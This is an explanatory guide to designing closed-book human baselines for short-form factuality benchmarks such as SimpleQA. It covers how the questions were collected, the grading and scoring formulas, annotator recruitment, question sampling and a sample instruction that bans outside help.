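# Human baselines with an "I don't know" option for short-form factuality benchmarks

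## What a short-form factuality score measures

A short-form factuality benchmark is a set of brief factual questions, each with one short reference answer. Researchers use it to measure how much a language model can recall and how often it makes things up. The model answers closed-book, meaning without a search engine or any other source, and may abstain by saying something like "I don't know". The best-known example is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024. A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same questions under specified conditions. For most comparisons, it is natural to give people the same conditions as the model, so they answer from memory and may say they don't know.

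SimpleQA scores are hard to interpret without a human baseline. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024, answered 38% of the questions correctly. That would be a failing mark in a school exam, where the questions cover a syllabus the class has studied and the pass mark is based on long experience of what students manage. SimpleQA has no syllabus or pass mark, so a score of 40% might be far above what a well-read adult could achieve, or below it. The meaning of a score also depends on how OpenAI chose the questions, how a grader marks the answers, and which of several formulas is used to calculate the score from the marks.

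### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

The benchmark holds 4,326 questions. Three of them, lightly reworded, give the flavour:

- Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?
- Which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*?
- Whom did the British linguist Bernard Comrie marry in 1985?

The answers are Michio Sugeno, KVOS-TV and Akiko Kumahira. The way the questions were written makes these answers easy to look up but hard to know from memory. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), the company hired people to browse the web and write short questions with answers. These writers could use the web throughout, so nobody involved needed to know an answer already.

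*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules for its question writers. Every question had to have a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" could be answered with either Chicago or a law firm, so a writer had to ask "which city" or "which company". The answer could not change over time, so a question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season. The question also had to be answerable as of 31 December 2023, and the writer had to link to a page that supported the answer. A second question writer then answered it without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the two writers' sources came from at least two different websites.

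The resulting questions lean towards facts that web pages record precisely. About a third of the answers are dates and about a quarter are people's names. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions.

The most important rule for comparing models with people is that every question had to draw a wrong answer from at least one of four OpenAI models of the time. For most of the project, these were GPT-4 versions of various dates. The writer graded the models' answers while drafting each question and had to start again with a new question if none was wrong. An abstention did not count as a wrong answer, so the writer would also have had to replace a question that all four declined to answer. Keeping questions because particular models got them wrong is called adversarial collection.

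A SimpleQA score measures the share of facts a model knows within a sample that the question writers picked to be difficult for certain models. It does not estimate the share a model knows in general or on any subject. OpenAI did not remove the questions that people could answer from memory, or even find out which ones those were, so a comparison with people on this sample is biased against those models.

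Wei and colleagues worried about a narrower version of this problem, that the questions might be hard only for OpenAI's own models. They were somewhat reassured by the low scores of the Claude models from its rival Anthropic, the best of which, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 28.9% right. This is fair evidence that the questions are hard for other models too, but it doesn't show whether they are hard for people. Scores also change whenever the filter changes. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped the questions that had become too easy from its own factuality benchmark. Most models scored lower on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, than on the previous one, although the models had not got worse.

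### The three grades

A grader compares each answer with the reference answer. For SimpleQA, the grader is a version of ChatGPT with written instructions, and it gives each answer one of three grades. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question asking which Dutch player scored a goal from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

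- **Correct:** "Wout Weghorst", or a longer answer that adds the minutes of his goals.
- **Incorrect:** "Virgil van Dijk". An answer that names both van Dijk and Weghorst is incorrect as well, because half of it contradicts the reference answer, and hedging does not rescue it.
- **Not attempted:** "I don't know the answer to that question", or a suggestion that the user look it up.

The grade "not attempted" covers any answer that neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it. Two answers that show the same knowledge can get different grades. One example in the grader's instructions asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha. The answer "Malia" alone is graded incorrect, but an answer that names Malia and admits to being unsure about the other child is graded not attempted. Wei and colleagues did not formally study the grader, but they read 300 graded answers,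 100 of each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades.

### From grades to scores

The correct rate, C, is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the error rate, I, is the share that it answers incorrectly. The attempt rate is A = C + I, and the abstention rate is 1 − A. The "correct given attempted" score is C/A.

Neither C nor C/A will do alone. C treats a wrong answer and an abstention alike, so a model, or a person, can only gain by guessing. C/A has the opposite weakness: somebody who answers one question correctly and abstains on the other 4,325 scores 100%. For a single number, Wei and colleagues therefore take the harmonic mean of the two, the F-score, which simplifies:

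F = 2 · C · (C/A) / (C + C/A) = 2C / (1 + A)

A model can raise its F-score by abstaining instead of answering wrongly. A model that attempts every question has A = 1, so F equals C. If a model gets 30% of the questions right, its F-score is 30% when it answers all the others wrongly and 46% when it abstains on them.

Four of the models that Wei and colleagues tested show how far the measures can part ways (all figures in percent):

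| Model | Correct (C) | Incorrect (I) | Not attempted | Correct given attempted (C/A) | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 20.6 | 8.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 44.5 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 47.0 | 44.8 |

One entry differs from the published table. Wei and colleagues give GPT-4o's correct given attempted as 38.0, but this score is C divided by the fraction of questions attempted, so it cannot be lower than C. The division gives 38.6, which is consistent with their F-score of 38.4. The error is small, and anyone with the three basic rates can check the other scores the same way.

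Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o have similar F-scores, but they would feel different to a user because GPT-4o gave a false answer to six questions in ten and Sonnet to fewer than four. A single measure can still hide such differences between much newer models. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on closed-book questions than Mythos 5 did and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy is slightly lower than the older model's, although it would look like an improvement if only the correct rate were reported.

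The F-score also leaves considerable room for guessing, because a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. With c questions correct, i incorrect and n not attempted, F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n). Turning one abstention into an attempt adds 1 to the denominator, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the attempt has a chance q of being right, it adds 2q to the numerator on average. The fraction therefore rises when 2q is greater than F, or q is greater than F/2. A model or person with an F-score of 40% gains on average from any guess with a better than one-in-five chance of being right. Wei and colleagues, who credit the point to the computer scientist Adam Kalai, warn that a guess raises the expected F-score when its chance of being right is above one half, but that threshold applies only in the limiting case of a perfect scorer.

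To close the loophole, Wei and colleagues suggest setting a penalty p for wrong answers and scoring C − pI, with abstentions worth nothing. At p = 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets −7 points out of a hundred and GPT-4o gets −23, so their order reverses. At p = 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are right, which none of the models in the 2024 tests achieved. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Artificial Analysis' benchmark, uses p = 1 for its main score.

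### Three meanings of "hallucination rate"

Companies often publish a "hallucination rate" next to the correct rate. All versions count the same wrong answers but divide by different totals.

The simplest version is the error rate I. In the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) defines the hallucination rate by whether the model answered the question incorrectly. In that card, o4-mini answers 23.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 75.0%, so it abstains on the remaining 1.6%. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* is less explicit and describes the rate only as how often the model hallucinated.

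A second version of the hallucination rate divides wrong answers by attempts, I/A. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark with short questions that a language model generates from Wikipedia pages, uses this version. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model declined 83% of the questions and got 48% of the rest wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore 48%, although its wrong answers make up only about 8% of the whole set.

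Jackson and colleagues use a third version, I/(1 − C), which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. Their grader has a fourth grade, "partially correct", which counts in the denominator. The rate is meant to measure what a model does when it does not know the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions. Artificial Analysis still defines the rate this way.

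Applied to the SimpleQA results of 2024, the three formulas give the following (in percent):

| Formula | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, share of all questions | 19.6 | 36.1 | 60.8 |
| I/A, share of attempts | 79.4 | 55.5 | 61.4 |
| I/(1 − C), share of answers not correct | 20.7 | 50.8 | 98.4 |

Claude 3 Haiku is the best of the three models on two of the formulas and the worst on the other. A group of people who know few of the answers and readily admit it would score much like Haiku. Their published "hallucination rate" could make them seem very careful or very unreliable for the same answers, depending on the formula.

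When a figure comes without a formula, adding C and I can catch some mistakes, because the total cannot exceed 100%. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an item in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Under that definition, C and I would total 142%. Artificial Analysis itself divides incorrect answers by all the questions the model did not answer correctly. The model was therefore wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives the newsletter's net score of 13, within rounding.

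### What the 94.4% agreement check measured

The SimpleQA paper reports that OpenAI drew 1,000 questions at random from the completed dataset and had a third question writer answer them. The grader marked 94.4% of the answers correct, but this figure is not a human baseline, though it looks like one.

Wei and colleagues then read the 56 answers that the grader had marked wrong. The grader was mistaken in 15 cases. Seven answers were incomplete, such as a year where the question asked for month and year, and six contradicted the source the third writer cited for them. The remaining 28 exposed faults in the questions. Some questions were ambiguous, for example about whether a distance between cities was by road or by air. For others, reputable sources conflicted, as on the date when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Others had two right answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic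 Rolls-Royce was at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. The estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty comes from these 28 cases.

The third writer cited sources, so this was an open-book exercise. It shows that a person with web access usually arrives at the answer in the key, partly because OpenAI had already removed every question on which two such people disagreed. This is a useful check on the answer key, though it would miss an error if all three people relied on the same mistaken page. It doesn't measure what people know from memory, and neither Wei and colleagues' paper nor OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark reports a closed-book human score.

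This misreading still circulates. The software vendor Steel.dev's page *SimpleQA* lists a "human score" of about 94% beside a top model score of about 97%. It gives no source for the human figure, which probably comes from the third question writer. The page attributes the 97% to OpenAI's o3, but further down it lists o3's score as 49.4%.

### What SimpleQA Verified repaired

A year later, researchers at two of Google's research divisions reviewed the questions again and cut them from 4,326 to 1,000 in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). They first allowed only one question per source page, which removed more than a quarter of the set. Then they removed near-duplicates. SimpleQA contained 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, presumably because a question writer had found a formula that worked and kept using it. The researchers removed another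 809 questions because the source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content, a reason unrelated to the questions' quality. A further cut balanced the topics and answer types and left 1,218 questions.

Haas and colleagues looked for conflicting sources only after these earlier cuts. They removed 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions, about 12%, which is four times OpenAI's 3% estimate of the share of faulty questions. Their test differed from OpenAI's, but their earlier filtering probably also contributed to the gap. In every earlier cut except the one for website restrictions, they had preferred to keep questions that three leading models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) all got wrong. When a reference answer is wrong, even a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so selecting for difficulty also selects for faulty questions. OpenAI's original adversarial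 collection had the same effect, which is a reason to treat the 3% as a minimum.

Haas and colleagues also changed the marking. Numerical answers now have an acceptable range. For example, if the key gives 8,282 United Nations volunteers, any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 is correct, whereas the old instructions marked 8,333 as incorrect. An answer that lists several candidates without settling on one now counts as "not attempted" instead of incorrect. Both changes ought to help people at least as much as models, since people tend to remember numbers roughly and to think aloud.

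The repairs made the benchmark easier. The F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0% to 58.4% between the check for conflicting sources and the new number ranges. To restore the difficulty, Haas and colleagues discarded 73 more questions that leading models all answered correctly, and the score fell back to 55.6%. So the final score again depends partly on a choice about how hard the test should be for models.

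The answer key still contains errors. One of the sample questions that Haas and colleagues print asks for the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, and gives the answer as 33.7738, which is the city's longitude. Lilongwe lies about 14 degrees south of the equator, so an annotator (a person answering the questions for a human baseline) who gave the correct latitude would be marked wrong.

Like its predecessor, SimpleQA Verified has no human score. Haas and colleagues found that models reach nearly perfect results when they may use tools such as search, which is comparable to the third question writer's 94.4%. Without tools, the choice of formula matters as much as it does for SimpleQA. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and scored 19.2% as a correct rate, 28.3% as an F-score and 54.1% as correct given attempted. Haas and colleagues rank models by the F-score.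 Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page gives the plain correct rate, since August 2026 with an added prompt that discourages abstention. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, an open-source implementation of both benchmarks, reports the shares of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers separately, along with the two derived scores. A published human baseline also needs to include those three shares, because every other measure can be calculated from them.

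## Choosing the people and the questions

A claim that a model "beats humans" on SimpleQA doesn't specify which humans. A typical adult, a university graduate, a specialist in the question's field and a trivia champion would probably get very different closed-book scores. Whoever runs the baseline should therefore write down the claim, then recruit the people it is about.

### Four groups and the claims they support

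The scores suggested here for each group are inferences, mostly from general-knowledge tests that are much easier than SimpleQA.

A baseline of ordinary adults can support the claim that a model knows more facts than most people do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes such a baseline for cognitive tests in general. It would use a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, response format and tools as the model. The model's result is the percentage of these people it outperforms. On SimpleQA, most such adults would probably get a few percent right at best and say "I don't know" to much of the rest, so a model could outperform most of them with a low score. If 99 adults in 100 score below 10%, models scoring 15% and 70% both land in the top percentile.

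Comparing a model with graduates can support the claim that it knows more than an educated person. Graduates should score higher than adults in general, though perhaps not by much. In *The predictors of general knowledge* (2021), Buades-Sitjar, Boada and colleagues report on 48,234 people in Spain who each answered 60 multiple-choice questions. Scores rose with years of study, and with age up to about 50, but age, gender, education and socioeconomic status together explained only 16% of the variation. Some of the rest is due to which questions each person happened to get, but much of it probably reflects differences between people with similar demographics. Students are cheap and easy to recruit, but a baseline of 21-year-olds would probably understate what graduates in general know, because scores rise with age.

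Specialists' results support claims only about their own field, and only when the questions come from that field. For example, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) gave neuroscience questions to neuroscientists with an average of ten years' experience. Calling participants "experts" is too vague for a reader to check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires reports to state participants' specific domain of expertise, along with their education or relevant experience.

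Comparing a model with trivia champions supports the strongest claim, that the model outdoes the best human memories for miscellaneous facts. Champions should have the highest overall score of the four groups. Their lead may be smaller than on a quiz show, because they study what quizzes ask, and quizzes rarely ask for facts as obscure as whom Bernard Comrie married. They need a record from real competitions. The top scorer among 50 annotators doesn't count as a champion, because the top score is partly due to luck. Burnell and colleagues raise a related problem: when models are compared with the best person in a sample, the uncertainty around the maximum score is hard to quantify.

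A baseline can include several groups if it gives separate results for each. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of models' cognitive abilities, has a human baseline of 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. An average over all 36 would mostly reflect the decision to recruit equal numbers from each group.

### Why obscure facts make the choice matter more

A reasoning puzzle usually contains most of what a person needs to solve it, so people from different professions can compete on fairly equal terms. But nobody can work out who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They need to have come across the name, which depends on their job, their hobbies and where they grew up. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, an article on how psychologists construct tests, quotes the view that there are "probably as many domains of knowledge as there are occupations".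 Research described in *Measuring planetary health knowledge* gives a lower count of four broad areas containing 34 subjects, which is still far more than one person can master.

A published expert baseline has to state who answered which questions, because this can change the score considerably. Suppose a benchmark has ten equally large topics and there are ten specialists, one per topic, who each know 30% of the answers in their own topic and 2% in each of the others. A specialist who answers the whole benchmark scores 4.8%. If each specialist answers only the questions in their own topic, the group scores 30%. Either figure could be published as "expert performance", although the specialists are equally knowledgeable in both cases.

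### Recruiting and screening

Finding real specialists is harder than it looks. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compared language models with 73 people at deciding whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, nobody in particular or one specific person. The study shows what can go wrong with recruitment, although its grammar task doesn't test memory.

| Group | People | Accuracy |
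|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who listed "English language" as a skill | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other crowdworkers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with strong results in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

Hartmann recruited the crowdworkers through the website Prolific, and they were native English speakers, unlike the students. Self-declared expertise made no visible difference. Hartmann suspects that the label "English language" didn't clearly convey linguistics to the people who ticked it. The study is better evidence against relying on self-declared expertise than for recruiting locally. There were only seven students, and their lead over the self-declared experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of them had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which gave them some exposure to the subject.

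Some crowdworkers also lie to get into a study. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* cites a report on several studies in which 24% to 83% of respondents were probable impostors, depending on the study. Asking for evidence of a degree or job is safer, as is setting a short qualifying quiz in the field with questions that are not in the baseline. The invitation should not reveal which answers qualify.

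Screening people by their results on the baseline itself is riskier. Duñabeitia, Griffin and colleagues (2016), in *The Spanish General Knowledge Norms*, tested 317 students and kept the 294 who got at least 20% of the questions right, treating lower scores as a sign of inattention. That was defensible on their questions, where the students they kept averaged about 38%. On SimpleQA, the same rule might remove nearly every honest annotator. Hartmann also formed a "performance-selected" group by removing people who did worse than chance on certain check items and then keeping the more accurate half of the rest. This group averaged 78.5%, about ten points above the crowdworkers as a whole. The selection suits Hartmann's aim of imitating a researcher who picks good assistants, but it would be circular in a baseline meant to show what people know.

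Attention checks should use questions whose answers everybody knows, so that a person who knows none of the benchmark answers can still pass. The neuroscience study included two such "catch trials" and excluded 31 of its 202 recruits, partly for failing them.

### Country and language

*KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) is a Korean counterpart to SimpleQA, with 938 questions about Korean culture, from history to television variety shows. The researchers compared the largest model from each of several families on both benchmarks. Meta's Llama 3.1-70B ranked first on SimpleQA but sixth on KoSimpleQA, where it answered 15.6% of the questions correctly. HCX SEED-14B, a Korean model a fifth the size, rose from eighth to first, with 31.6% correct on KoSimpleQA. Several of the researchers work for Naver, the company behind HCX, but the pattern extends to other firms' models. Kanana 1.5-2.1B,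 also Korean, beat the far larger Chinese model Qwen 3-32B.

The language of the questions affects scores even when their subject stays the same. When Ko and colleagues translated questions from Korean into English, HCX's correct rate fell from 31.6% to 8.5% and its abstention rate rose from 6.1% to 44.9%.

Ko and colleagues tested no people, but psychologists have found a similar effect of culture in humans. Wertgen and Richter (2023), in *General knowledge norms*, gave 512 people in Germany, mostly students, questions from a set of 356, of which 299 came from an American collection and 57 were new questions about Germany or Europe. The new questions made up 16% of the set but 20 of the 33 questions that at least 90% of people could answer. About 39% of the questions had a success rate below 10%, and all of these came from the American collection. Duñabeitia and colleagues tried to avoid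 the problem by dropping questions such as the capital of Kentucky. Even so, the order of difficulty for their Spanish students only partly matched the American order, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean an identical order).

A human baseline for SimpleQA has to state where its annotators live, where they grew up and how well they read English. Someone from Bogotá is more likely than someone from Seattle to know the answers to the benchmark's questions about Colombian municipalities. If annotators answer translated questions, the model should answer the same translation.

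### Drawing the questions

Few people will answer a whole benchmark, so most baselines will need a sample of questions. Students in a study by Duñabeitia and colleagues took 75 to 90 minutes to answer 132 short-answer questions and rate the difficulty of each. At that pace, one person would need eight sessions of that length for the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and 33 for the 4,326 in the original SimpleQA.

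A convenient sample, such as questions on a few interesting topics, can decide the result in advance. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 open-weight models on French quiz questions covering 288 topics. They then gave five French speakers questions from the models' six best and six worst topics. The models beat the people on the first six and lost on the other six. This is partly because choosing topics by the models' scores makes those scores more extreme than the people's. But the result is also consistent with a real difference between what is difficult for people and what is difficult for models. All 30 models correctly answered a question about the diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville in India, while only four correctly answered one about what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, receives.

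A human baseline can use a random sample of questions from the whole benchmark, but a stratified sample is usually better. Researchers divide the questions by topic, then draw at random from each topic in proportion to its size. If a topic makes up 15% of the benchmark, it gets 30 of 200 sampled questions. Stratifying by answer type is also worthwhile, because dates and names may differ in difficulty.

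The *AGORA* benchmark (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is open-book, with AI agents searching large collections of office documents to answer 362 questions, but its sampling method can also be used for short-form factuality benchmarks. For the human baseline, the researchers randomly drew 40 questions, five from each of eight fields. They also required each model's accuracy on the sample to be close to its accuracy on the full set, and the models' ranking to stay the same. The strongest model scored 60.0% on the sample and 59.4% on the full set. Without these requirements, a random draw of 40 would miss that model's full-set score by seven points or more about a third of the time.

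The condition controls only the totals. In the business field, the strongest model got 72% on the full set but 40% on the five sampled questions, and two others fell from around 40% to zero. Such a sample is therefore unsuitable for comparing people with models field by field. Taking five questions from each field also ignores the fields' sizes, so agriculture makes up a fifth of the benchmark but an eighth of the sample. Weighting the human scores by the true sizes changes the total only slightly here, from 82.5% to 81.9%.

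Guo and colleagues argue that the rule cannot favour people because it uses only the models' results. It does prevent anyone from picking questions that people happened to get right. But a sample of average difficulty for models can still be unusually easy or hard for people, as Mosolova and Seddah's results suggest. The rule is worth using alongside stratified sampling. On SimpleQA, the sample should match each model's abstention rate as well as its rate of correct answers.

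People who wrote or checked a question should not answer it. Guo and colleagues followed this rule. In the neuroscience study, participants also reported after each question whether they had already come across the study it was about, and their answers were dropped if they had. SimpleQA's questions are public, so annotators should be able to report that they recognise a question from the benchmark.

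The models have to answer exactly the questions the people answered. Hartmann's best annotator scored 95.7% on one portion of the data, while one configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 93.1% on all of it. On the annotator's portion, that configuration scored 87.0%, so the gap on the same questions was 8.7 points rather than 2.6.

### How many questions each person should answer

Tired people do worse, and on a memory test they may also start typing "I don't know" to finish sooner. In *SearchQA*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) gave 13 master's students up to 40 minutes to answer as many *Jeopardy!* questions as they could, using search-engine snippets. The students scored lower than expected. Dunn and colleagues suspected that exhaustion and the poor quality of the snippets were among the causes, but tested neither explanation. Because the students set their own number of questions, that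 number varied widely (mean 47, standard deviation 30), and the fastest students counted for much more in any average over answers.

A fixed number of questions, a random order for each person and scheduled breaks deal with most of this. *AwarenessBench*, whose test can take up to five hours, recommends a break every 60 to 90 minutes. A longer set is better spread over several days, as Martín-Luengo, Zinchenko and colleagues (2024) did with the 500 questions in *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults*.

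With a budget for 2,000 answers, a researcher could ask 10 people 200 questions each or 200 people 10 questions each. Existing studies range widely between such extremes:

| Study | People | Questions per person | Questions in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martín-Luengo and colleagues | 155 | 500 | 500 |
| Duñabeitia and colleagues | 294 | 132 | 132 |
| Wertgen and Richter | 512 | 142 on average | 356 |
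| Hartmann | 73 | 48 | 174 |
| Buades-Sitjar and colleagues | 48,234 | 60 | 1,270 |

To estimate the average score of a large group, it is better to ask many people a few questions each than to ask a few people many questions. If one of ten people is a chess historian or never admits ignorance, that affects a tenth of the data. Having many people matters even more for the abstention rate than for the correct rate, because willingness to say "I don't know" differs from person to person.

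A claim about individuals needs many questions per person. Placing a model at a percentile of the population requires a usable score for each person, and ten hard questions don't provide one. Someone who knows 5% of the answers has a 60% chance of getting none of the ten right, and would look the same as someone who knows nothing. Longer sessions also make sense with specialists, because there are few of them and each one takes effort to find and verify.

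Overlapping blocks are a reasonable compromise. Hartmann divided the pronoun data into four blocks of 48 items, with some items common to all four. For SimpleQA, three blocks of 100 questions, 20 of them shared, would cover 260 questions in sittings of about an hour. With 20 people randomly assigned to each block, every question would get at least 20 answers, and scores on the shared questions would show whether one block happened to get more knowledgeable people. Whether 60 people are enough depends on how precise the final average has to be.

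## Ruling out search engines and other outside help

SimpleQA's questions are easy to look up, so annotators have to work without search engines, as the model does, and without chatbots, notes or help from friends. This rule is much harder to enforce than to write, and because the questions are so obscure, a few people who break it can badly inflate the average score.

### What the ban makes equal

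Under closed-book conditions, neither the model nor the annotator can consult anything after seeing the question, so both must rely on what they have already learned. Researchers need to check this for the model too, because many chat apps search the web by default. It is safer to run the model through its developer's API with every tool turned off.

Even without outside help, the model and the person are unequal in many ways. Developers train models on a large share of the public web, almost certainly including Wikipedia, which is a source for most of SimpleQA's questions. The page with the answer was therefore probably in the model's training data, while a typical annotator has never seen it. The claim that a model knows more facts than a person is about what each can recall, however they learned it, so this difference is no reason to handicap the model. But the comparison can't show that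 the model learns better than a person, because the person has read only a tiny fraction as much.

The model is also faster and doesn't get tired. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, where they can list candidates and check them against each other. An annotator with blank paper and enough time can do some of the same, so a ban on notes should cover only notes made beforehand.

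### The case for letting people search

Almost everyone would look up who won an engineering award in 2010 rather than try to remember it. For somebody deciding whether to trust an AI assistant, the realistic alternative is a search engine, so it seems fairer to compare the assistant with a person who can use one.

*Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025), from the UK Health Security Agency, tested models on more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions about British public health guidance. The researchers wanted to know whether asking a chatbot is riskier than looking for the same guidance on Google. The right comparison for that is a person with Google, so they allowed search engines in their human baseline, but no AI tools. Five colleagues who were not public health specialists answered 600 of the questions between them, and were advised to spend no more than two minutes per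 question on average. They got 88% right. The best models, which had no search tool, got over 90%.

Allowing search engines would be the wrong way to find out who knows more, because a person's score would then depend mostly on how well they search and how long they are allowed to, and much less on what they know. In *QUASAR*, Dhingra, Mazaitis and Cohen (2017) gave trivia questions to one keen quizzer, who worked from memory, and to a few non-experts, who could search a collection of short web extracts. The quizzer scored 60.4% and the non-experts 60.6% on word overlap with the reference answer. With so few people, the near-tie is partly luck, but it suggests that search can hide differences between the groups a baseline might recruit.

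The two conditions answer different questions, and the model's own access to search matters as much as the person's:

| | Person from memory | Person with search |
|---|---|---|
| **Model without search** | Which of them can recall more facts? | Is asking this model better than searching for yourself? |
| **Model with search** | No useful question, since only the model can look things up | Which of them is better at finding facts? |

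A model with search should be compared with a person who can also search, as in the human test for OpenAI's BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. On SimpleQA, that comparison would show little because both would find nearly all the answers.

### How much the condition changes the score

Two recent benchmarks tested the same people on the same questions with and without outside material. Neither is a test like SimpleQA, but both show how much that material can change a human score.

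*MMVU* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) asks questions about specialist videos, such as recordings of chemical reactions. Three graduate students and two of the researchers answered 120 questions from their own knowledge, then used the internet and textbooks to revise any answers they doubted. (The paper lists five participants and later refers to four, but the published percentages fit five.) Their average score rose from 49.7% to 86.8%. Nobody made a second attempt without the internet, so some of the gain may come from having another four hours to reconsider.

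OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 66.7% on the full test set, 17 points above the closed-book figure and 20 below the open-book one. Zhao and colleagues compare it with the open-book figure and conclude that the model falls well short of human experts. With the other figure, they could have reported that it beat them. The condition even changed which subjects people found hardest. Engineering had the highest closed-book score of the four disciplines and the lowest open-book score:

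| Discipline | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Science | 54.7% | 86.7% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 44.7% | 92.7% |
| Healthcare | 42.7% | 84.7% |

In the other benchmark, *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 11 people played text adventure games and then answered questions about their own play, such as what they had been carrying at a certain step. They got 23.2% right from memory and 65.6% "open-book", which here means with a log of the game rather than with web access.

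When Li and colleagues raised the limit from 60 to 180 seconds per question for a subset of five games, the open-book score was 71.6%, six points above the original figure. The closed-book score was 25.1%, only about two points higher. People usually remember an answer within seconds or not at all, but they can always keep searching. An open-book baseline is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the time limit, which affects a closed-book baseline much less.

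The gap would probably be wider on SimpleQA than in either study. With a browser and enough patience, most adults might go from a few percent correct to nearly the 94% that OpenAI's third question writer reached.

### An instruction that can be used as it stands

The following wording is for annotators who answer online or in a supervised room:

> This test is about obscure facts. Most people know very few of the answers and some people know none, so expect a low score.
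>
> Please answer from memory only. Until you have finished the whole test, including any breaks, do not use:
>
> - a search engine or any other website
> - an AI chatbot or voice assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Siri
> - books, or notes you made earlier
> - help from another person
>
> You may use blank paper. If you don't know an answer, choose "I don't know".
>
> Your score does not affect your pay. You will receive the full amount even if you get nothing right.
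>
> Will you answer all the questions without outside help? (Yes / No)

The list is explicit because some people may not think of asking a chatbot as looking something up. *Cheating on Political Knowledge Questions in Online Surveys* (Clifford and Jerit, 2016) argues that people look up answers less to impress the researcher than to feel knowledgeable themselves. The evidence for this is only suggestive, but 19 people in one of the paper's surveys complained of embarrassment at not knowing the answers. The opening lines address this motive, since people who expect to know almost nothing have less to be embarrassed about.

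The line about pay removes another temptation. In *Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys*, DeBell discusses an earlier experiment in which people got more answers right when they were paid a dollar for each correct one. The researchers took this as a sign that people were thinking harder, but DeBell points out that the money may have motivated them to search instead.

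A benchmark can borrow instructions from political surveys if it removes their usual request that people who are unsure give their best guess. That request would spoil any measurement of how often people admit that they don't know.

### What a few look-ups do to the average

Suppose annotators who keep to the rules get 5% of the questions right. One annotator in ten ignores the rules, looks up every question and finds the right answer 90% of the time. The measured score is then

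0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90% = 4.5% + 9% = 13.5%.

The measured score is nearly three times the true one, and two thirds of the correct answers come from one tenth of the people. A model that scored 10% would seem to know less than the annotators although it knew twice as much. With the same assumptions, other shares of rule-breakers give:

| Annotators who look everything up | Measured score |
|---|---|
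| None | 5.0% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 3% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 25% | 26.3% |

If the true score is c, and a share u of the annotators look everything up and answer a share s of the questions correctly, the measured score is c + u(s − c). The inflation, u(s − c), is largest when c is small. On an easy quiz where people get 60% right without help, one in ten annotators looking everything up and getting 90% right would add only three points. Survey researchers can therefore sometimes tolerate a level of cheating that would make a SimpleQA baseline useless.

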